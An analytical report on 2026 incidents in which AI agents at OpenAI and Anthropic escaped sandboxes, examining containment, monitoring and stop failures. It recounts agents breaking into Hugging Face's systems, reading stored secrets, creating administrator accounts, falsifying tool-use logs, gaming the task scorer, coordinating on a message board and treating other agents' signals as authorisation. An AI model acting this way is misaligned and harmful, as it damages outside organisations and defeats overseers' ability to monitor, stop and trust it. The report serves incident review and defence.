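In 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic left their test environments and broke into other organisations' computer systems. These environments, called sandboxes, restrict an agent from the start. The agent can run programs but should not be able to reach the company's other systems or, in most tests, the internet. The incidents are the best evidence so far of how long restrictions hold against capable agents and how quickly people stop the agents once the restrictions fail.

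Much of that evidence comes from the companies themselves. In August 2026, OpenAI published a technical report on its agents' attack on Hugging Face, with many events timed to the minute. The main independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which two METR employees wrote with the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation.

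### The alert of 27 June

The agents in the OpenAI incident were working on ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had switched off some of their safeguards to measure their full ability. According to METR, about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software through Artifactory, a package service that many agents shared. In May, agents in training runs had begun leaving messages for each other there.

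On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to scanning inside its research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff still advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. Agents had gained administrator rights over Artifactory the evening before and kept those rights for about eight more days.

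The responders correctly traced the alarms to the evaluation, but that was a poor reason to carry on. Hacking tests set off security alarms, so responders could use the same explanation to dismiss almost any alarm during one. They should have asked whether the agents were doing something outside their task. The agents were, since the test didn't require them to scan the research network or exchange messages.

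Stopping the run would probably have been cheap. Suppose it would have wasted $100,000 of computing time but prevented $10 million of harm if the incident was real. Stopping would then have been worthwhile if the probability of a real incident was above about 1%. Both dollar figures are guesses, but the responders had already seen enough to put the probability well above that.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that an internal team also noticed an agent using the message board in late May, along with cases of forbidden internet access. Two groups of staff had therefore come across the board by the end of June, but when Artifactory failed a week later, the leaders responsible for the response did not realise that it existed or why it mattered. OpenAI accepts, with hindsight, that some of the early signs should have led to an earlier response.

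### Two days from shutdown to restart

Late on 4 July, the agents' heavy use of Artifactory made it unavailable. Staff repairing it the next day found an unauthorised user account and other signs that somebody had taken over the service. They took it offline, kept its storage as evidence and revoked the agents' credentials. OpenAI then rebuilt the service, removed the agents' shared credential, blocked the weakness they had used and limited the kinds of request they could make. It resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July.

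| Time (UTC) | Event | Time since the previous event |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 27 June | An alert leads to an investigation, but the run continues | |
| 5 July, 19:50 | Staff open a security incident | About 8 days |
| 6 July, 01:16 | The rebuilt service comes online | 5 hours 26 minutes |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the public internet again | 46 hours 50 minutes |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents obtain data from Hugging Face's production systems | 3 days 4½ hours |
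| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool raises a new alert | 8 days 7½ hours |
| 19 July, 17:37 | Responders begin to stop the runs | 5 hours 34 minutes |

The earliest runs in METR's data began at about 21:00 on 7 July, three hours before agents reached the internet. OpenAI had closed one route out, but the agents still had the same goals and a similar shared service.

The model had probably also learned to look for other routes around restrictions. OpenAI notes that it had trained the research model during the weeks when agents could use the message board and reach the internet. In some training tasks, agents earned a reward after getting around a restriction, which made them more likely to try again. Rebuilding the service erased the old messages without changing what the model had learned.

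A few early attempts to get out failed when the rebuilt service rejected three requests for outside addresses on 6 July. These failures would have been weak evidence that the repair worked, because an agent with a 10% chance of success on each attempt has a 73% chance of failing three times in a row.

The restart was also far too large for a first check. METR reports that OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of ExploitGym agents, many of which ran for several days. OpenAI could have restarted in stages, beginning with 300 agents. If one agent in a hundred would have tried to leave on its own, a batch of 300 would have had about a 95% chance of including at least one. Someone would still have had to read the logs before OpenAI launched the rest, but 300 transcripts are manageable, at least with a model's help.

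### How the attack ended

Agents were running commands on Hugging Face's production systems by the afternoon of 11 July. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling one small part of those systems to having administrator-level access in several.

METR found that a large share of the agents on the message board stopped at the same moment, around 01:30 on 12 July, including all eleven that it had identified as the attack's most important coordinators. METR suspects that an outside process killed the runs but does not know which one, and OpenAI's list of key events does not include the stop. OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were involved, so this stop, the most effective of the incident, may have been accidental. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

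Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, an alert about unusual activity by accounts connected with Artifactory finally led OpenAI to its own agents.

The agents kept acting while responders investigated. At 14:43, they were reading 956 stored secrets from OpenAI's cloud systems. By 15:59, they controlled one of the machines running their test environment, and at 16:48 an agent created a new administrator account. Another agent solved its assigned task at 17:34, three minutes before the first agents were stopped. Responders deleted the new account at 00:55 the next morning, almost 13 hours after the alert.

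OpenAI writes that it stopped the evaluations "shortly after investigating the initial alert". If so, the investigation accounted for most of the delay. The agents reached the secrets two hours and 40 minutes after the alert. Cutting their network access before investigating would probably have prevented this, and responders could have investigated just as thoroughly.

### The order of the restrictions

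OpenAI began with the evaluation and worked outwards to the network and the models.

| Date | What OpenAI restricted |
| --- | --- |
| 19 July, from 17:37 | ExploitGym runs in progress |
| 20 July, first hours | 22 administrator accounts and 6 programs that agents had created, and 311 storage areas that they had used for messages |
| 20 July | New ExploitGym runs, outbound network access from the research sandboxes, and access to Artifactory |
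| By 23 July | All reported work with the research model's family, and access to the models' weights |
| 25 July | All training and use of the research model and of models derived from it |
| 29 July | One more copy from the same family, which staff had only just identified |

Cutting outbound network access should have come first, even though it interrupts a lot of harmless research, because it covers every model and every test at once. The order actually used makes sense if the evaluation was the source of the problem. But on 19 July a different internal model, in a separate run, had found material that the earlier agents left in Artifactory and used it to regain administrator rights. Stopping one evaluation or one model would not have contained that.

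Stopping an agent also does not finish the containment. Staff have to find and remove the material it left behind, or the next agent can continue from there. OpenAI eventually rebuilt the whole affected cluster of machines, which is slow but more reliable than trying to find every hidden file.

The copy found on 29 July had been used little, which is presumably why staff overlooked it. It remained available for six days after OpenAI's teams reported that all work with the model's family had stopped. A company can restrict only the copies on its list, and researchers constantly save new versions of a model. With leases, every saved copy would need a key that expired after, say, a week unless somebody renewed it, so a forgotten copy would soon stop working without anyone having to find it. OpenAI has since moved the copies to restricted storage and begun to replace their encryption keys.

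### What METR and Redwood Research found

The three outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI between 29 July and 16 August. They read about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board. About 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

OpenAI writes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to look up solutions to their tasks, whereas METR concludes that they did so mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Many already had the right answer but expected the scorer to reject it because they had obtained it by cheating. OpenAI's August post also includes this explanation, so the two accounts differ partly in emphasis. The scorer did not check how answers were obtained, and the agents could have submitted theirs days earlier.

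The disagreement about the logs matters more to overseers. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate the record of tool use affected the logs its graders and monitors see. METR found at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, in which agents had falsified parts of that record to show a different action or result from the real one. These statements could both be true if OpenAI's graders and monitors use a different record from the one METR received. The falsifications METR found were small and obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones. These agents had taken control of part of the system that carried out their tool calls, which is a strong reason to have an enforcement point on another machine write the log.

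METR cites an estimate by ExploitGym's developers that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way. OpenAI says its models had never produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. This share may be lower than the developers' estimate because OpenAI's scorer also accepted answers obtained by cheating. Those 198 tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as any other task.

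An agent with an impossible task and a large budget will keep looking for other ways to succeed. Removing such tasks and giving the agent an acceptable way to stop are therefore both safety measures. OpenAI now trains its models to recognise a broken task and then ask for clarification or stop.

The investigation covered only 26 June to 13 July, so OpenAI's account is the only source for the five and a half hours between the alert and the stop on 19 July. It also did not cover OpenAI's response or the quality of its safeguards, so the decisions of 27 June and 7 July have had no outside review. OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report, but METR writes that, apart from the removals it noted, none was important to its conclusions.

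The investigators also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. METR found the model often unreliable and too ready to accept the other agents' view of events. METR saw no sign that it was lying but could not exclude this. The investigators had little alternative given the volume of text and the limited time, but it would have been useful to have a model from another developer read the transcripts as well.

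### Permission from other agents

The agents on the message board developed their own rules for approving each other's actions. They could ask others to hold off, veto a plan or give a signal to proceed. These rules resembled outside approval in some ways but provided almost none of its protection.

In one case OpenAI describes, an agent hesitated because running its code on Hugging Face's systems would do unauthorised harm. Another agent then posted a signal to go ahead, with a deadline of six minutes, and the first agent treated this as authorisation. In a case METR describes, an agent announced a risky step and promised to wait for vetoes, but allowed only about 40 seconds. Nobody objected in time, so it carried on.

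By 13 July, some agents had begun signing their messages cryptographically because others had impersonated them. A signature can prove which agent sent a message, but it doesn't authorise that agent to approve an attack. An enforcement point should therefore accept approvals only from people on a list the company keeps, and treat messages from other agents as untrusted text. OpenAI is now training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions, which makes mistakes less likely but doesn't rule them out.

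OpenAI reports that a few agents recognised the activity as unethical and left the board, while others tried to stop the transfer of private data. Their refusals did not stop the attack. If an agent has a simple way to report such activity to a person, one honest agent among 1,200 could be enough to trigger an investigation. But a company can't count on an agent reporting it, since over 90% of the agents active on the board when the attack began joined in.

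### A pause within 30 minutes

OpenAI's new rules give responders less freedom to let a suspicious run continue. Automatic monitors check the agents' reasoning and actions, and OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. The most severe alerts page somebody at any hour. If the people paged can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

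OpenAI requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning training and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For Astra-class models, the requirement also covers all other tool use. The company is building software that can halt all runs of a given evaluation or agent, and it plans to state more clearly who may stop a run and who may approve a restart.

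The most important change is that, under the new rule, a run stops unless somebody can show that the alert is false. On 27 June, the run continued because nobody had shown that it was dangerous. The new rule might not have changed that decision, though, because the responders might have counted their explanation, "it's a hacking test", as proof of a false alarm. OpenAI needs to define a false alarm as one in which the agent stayed within its task, not one in which staff know where the activity came from.

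If the 12:03 alert on 19 July had paged somebody immediately, the rule would have required a pause by 12:33, about five hours before the first stops. Even if the notification had taken the full 30 minutes, the deadline would have been 13:03, before the agents read the stored secrets.

The deadline works for attacks that develop over hours, as this one did, but it comes too late to stop a single irreversible action, which an enforcement point has to block in advance.

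The rule could also cause many interruptions. If OpenAI monitored 100,000 runs a day and 0.1% of them led to a false page, responders would get 100 false pages a day. At half an hour each, those would take 50 hours. OpenAI has not published the real numbers. Limiting pages to the most severe alerts should reduce the interruptions.

OpenAI claims that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, since the models' written reasoning often openly described what they were doing. But OpenAI had improved the monitors using what it learned from this incident, so their ability to detect it is weak evidence that they would detect a different one. A page also would not necessarily have prevented the breach, since the 27 June alert reached responders two weeks before it happened.

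OpenAI also reports that Auto-review, which uses a second model to approve actions, would have flagged many of the dangerous actions, and that the normal ChatGPT setup and instructions can make attacks on infrastructure over 100 times rarer in ExploitGym. If so, OpenAI had effective safeguards available and did not use them on its riskiest tests. It had a reason to leave them off, since safeguards can hide what a model is able to do. But a monitor that only watches doesn't affect the result until it stops a run, so OpenAI could have used one from the beginning.

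### The failure to stop on 20 September

The new arrangements had a serious test less than four weeks later, on 20 September, when an agent in an OpenAI training run got past its network restrictions. An alert followed in about 15 minutes, and a person responded about three minutes after that. But the automatic stop failed, and the run ended only after about two and a half hours.

Detection and staffing had clearly improved by September. In July, the agents had been back on the internet for more than 11 days before the alert that led to the first stops. But if the September alert paged someone at minute 15, responders should have paused the run by about minute 45. The run continued for at least an hour and 45 minutes after that.

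The time from alert to stop fell from 334 minutes in July to about 135 in September, assuming the two and a half hours began when the agent got out. Even so, an agent taking 60 actions a minute could take 8,100 actions in 135 minutes. A rule can set a deadline for deciding to stop an agent, but it can't ensure that the stop mechanism works. Companies need to test both the decision and the mechanism, and a drill with a harmless agent would reveal a broken stop command before an emergency.

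A lease, which is a permission that expires unless renewed, would be a better backup than a second stop command because it ends the run even if no message arrives. If the run had needed a new lease every five minutes, and the alert had blocked the next renewal, the agent could have taken about 300 more actions instead of thousands. The control would have to be outside the run, and the network and the tools would have to refuse any request without a valid lease.

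By 25 September, OpenAI had announced a pause of all other training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. The pause was much broader than OpenAI's first step on 19 July, when it began stopping the runs of a single evaluation. It must have been very disruptive, but it was reasonable once a stop mechanism had failed, because the same mechanism might have failed in other runs.

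### Anthropic's pauses

Anthropic's restrictions failed in a simpler way. The three break-ins it disclosed on 30 July happened after an outside partner mistakenly left a test environment connected to the internet. A few days later, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions during one of the institute's tests. The institute had given the model internet access on purpose, so a better-sealed sandbox would not have solved the problem.

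Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the correct setup of the environment. Anthropic paused several kinds of work with unreleased models while it added other layers. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) notes that OpenAI had already announced its own pause.

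| Work with unreleased models | Pause | Position on 31 August |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cyber evaluations by outside partners | After the incidents | Resumed under new rules |
| Anthropic's own cyber evaluations | Brief | Resumed with new safeguards |
| Higher-risk training environments | Several weeks | Most training resumed, but some environments still needed a manual review or a newer classifier |

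The main new safeguard is a classifier that checks for attempts to probe or escape the test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the tool call before the call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This reverses the order in OpenAI's August rules.

| | OpenAI's rules of August 2026 | Anthropic's classifier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First response | A notification, or a page for the most severe alerts | Block the call and end the task |
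| Decision to stop | Responders, within 30 minutes of the page | The classifier, immediately |
| If nobody answers | The run continues until OpenAI finishes building an automatic stop | The task has already ended |

Anthropic's order is better for evaluations. After a false trip, staff can repeat the lost test run the next day, but a missed escape can harm people outside the company. The classifier will still miss some attacks, so it should be one of several safeguards.

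Anthropic uses a slightly modified version of the classifier in training, because a model that loses its reward whenever the classifier catches it may learn to evade the classifier instead of stopping the behaviour. The same problem affects any restriction that a model can encounter repeatedly during training, and nobody has shown that a modified classifier fully solves it.

Anthropic now expects outside partners to follow similar rules. They should disconnect cyber tests from the internet by default and verify this before each evaluation. Before a large evaluation, they should have the model try to escape under close supervision and check that the task has a solution. A monitor should end any run in which the model exceeds its stated limits. Prompts should give those limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of descriptions ("You do not have internet access").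 In the July incidents, the description was false, and Anthropic thinks this may have helped lead the models to conclude that the real systems they had reached were simulated.

Anthropic had used a similar pause on its training environments before any of these incidents came to light. In April 2026, it stopped all changes to them for about a month because it was producing new environments faster than it could check them. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for faults such as impossible tasks or rewards for cheating, and put each back only after repairing it, which is close to a staged return. But Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty environments as false positives. OpenAI's responders made much the same mistake on 27 June, when they had an alert about real misbehaviour and let the run continue. Anthropic is now making it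 harder for reviewers to dismiss a warning.

To test whether faulty environments matter, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments that rewarded cheating. In simulations, the model tried to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not behave as badly. Another model simulated all the tool calls, and Anthropic has an interest in showing that its usual training is safer, so the experiment provides little evidence of how often real escapes will happen. It does support pausing training in an environment as soon as staff suspect that it rewards cheating, since each further day may teach the model to get around restrictions elsewhere.

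### A model that tried to abort

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions*, which also covers the January break-in that Anthropic found only in August. SecurityWeek reports that the model was an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

During the January run, the model repeatedly tried to abort, so the environment evidently did not act on its first attempt. There is very little reason to ignore an agent's request to stop during a test. Ending the run costs a few dollars or perhaps a few thousand, and the agent may have detected something that no monitor has.

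An abort command should therefore end the agent's permissions immediately and save the log, without requiring the agent to finish any other step. It should also alert a person, because whatever led the agent to stop may affect thousands of other runs. Some models may use the command to escape difficult tasks, which would make test results less useful. Evaluators can count aborted runs separately and read a sample of them. They should not remove the command or penalise every use of it, since a model that expects a penalty may keep going.

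Abort attempts are also much easier to search for than break-ins, because an agent that asks to stop usually does so in plain words or with a recognisable command, while a break-in can look like normal work in a hacking test. If Anthropic had sent every such request to a person, it might have found the January case within days instead of seven months. The other incidents might still have happened, because their causes were partly different, but the company would have had an early reason to check whether its partners' environments were offline.

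### Who decides on a restart

On their own authority, both companies have restarted most of the work they paused in the summer. On 26 August, OpenAI reported that some research was slowly resuming under the new controls and that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. It restarted that run two days later, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. The 20 September failure came about three weeks later. OpenAI has not linked the two events, but the timing suggests its tests before the restart did not include a convincing trial of the stop mechanism.

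OpenAI set a condition rather than a date for ending the pause that followed. The Associated Press reported that the company would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met, and it was presumably also confident in its safeguards on 7 July. A stricter condition would be a series of successful drills in which staff stop real runs of the same size within a set time while an outsider watches.

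The embedded assessors that OpenAI announced in November could be those outsiders. METR is well placed to watch such a drill because its assignment covers OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, but it has no power to keep the run paused if the drill fails.
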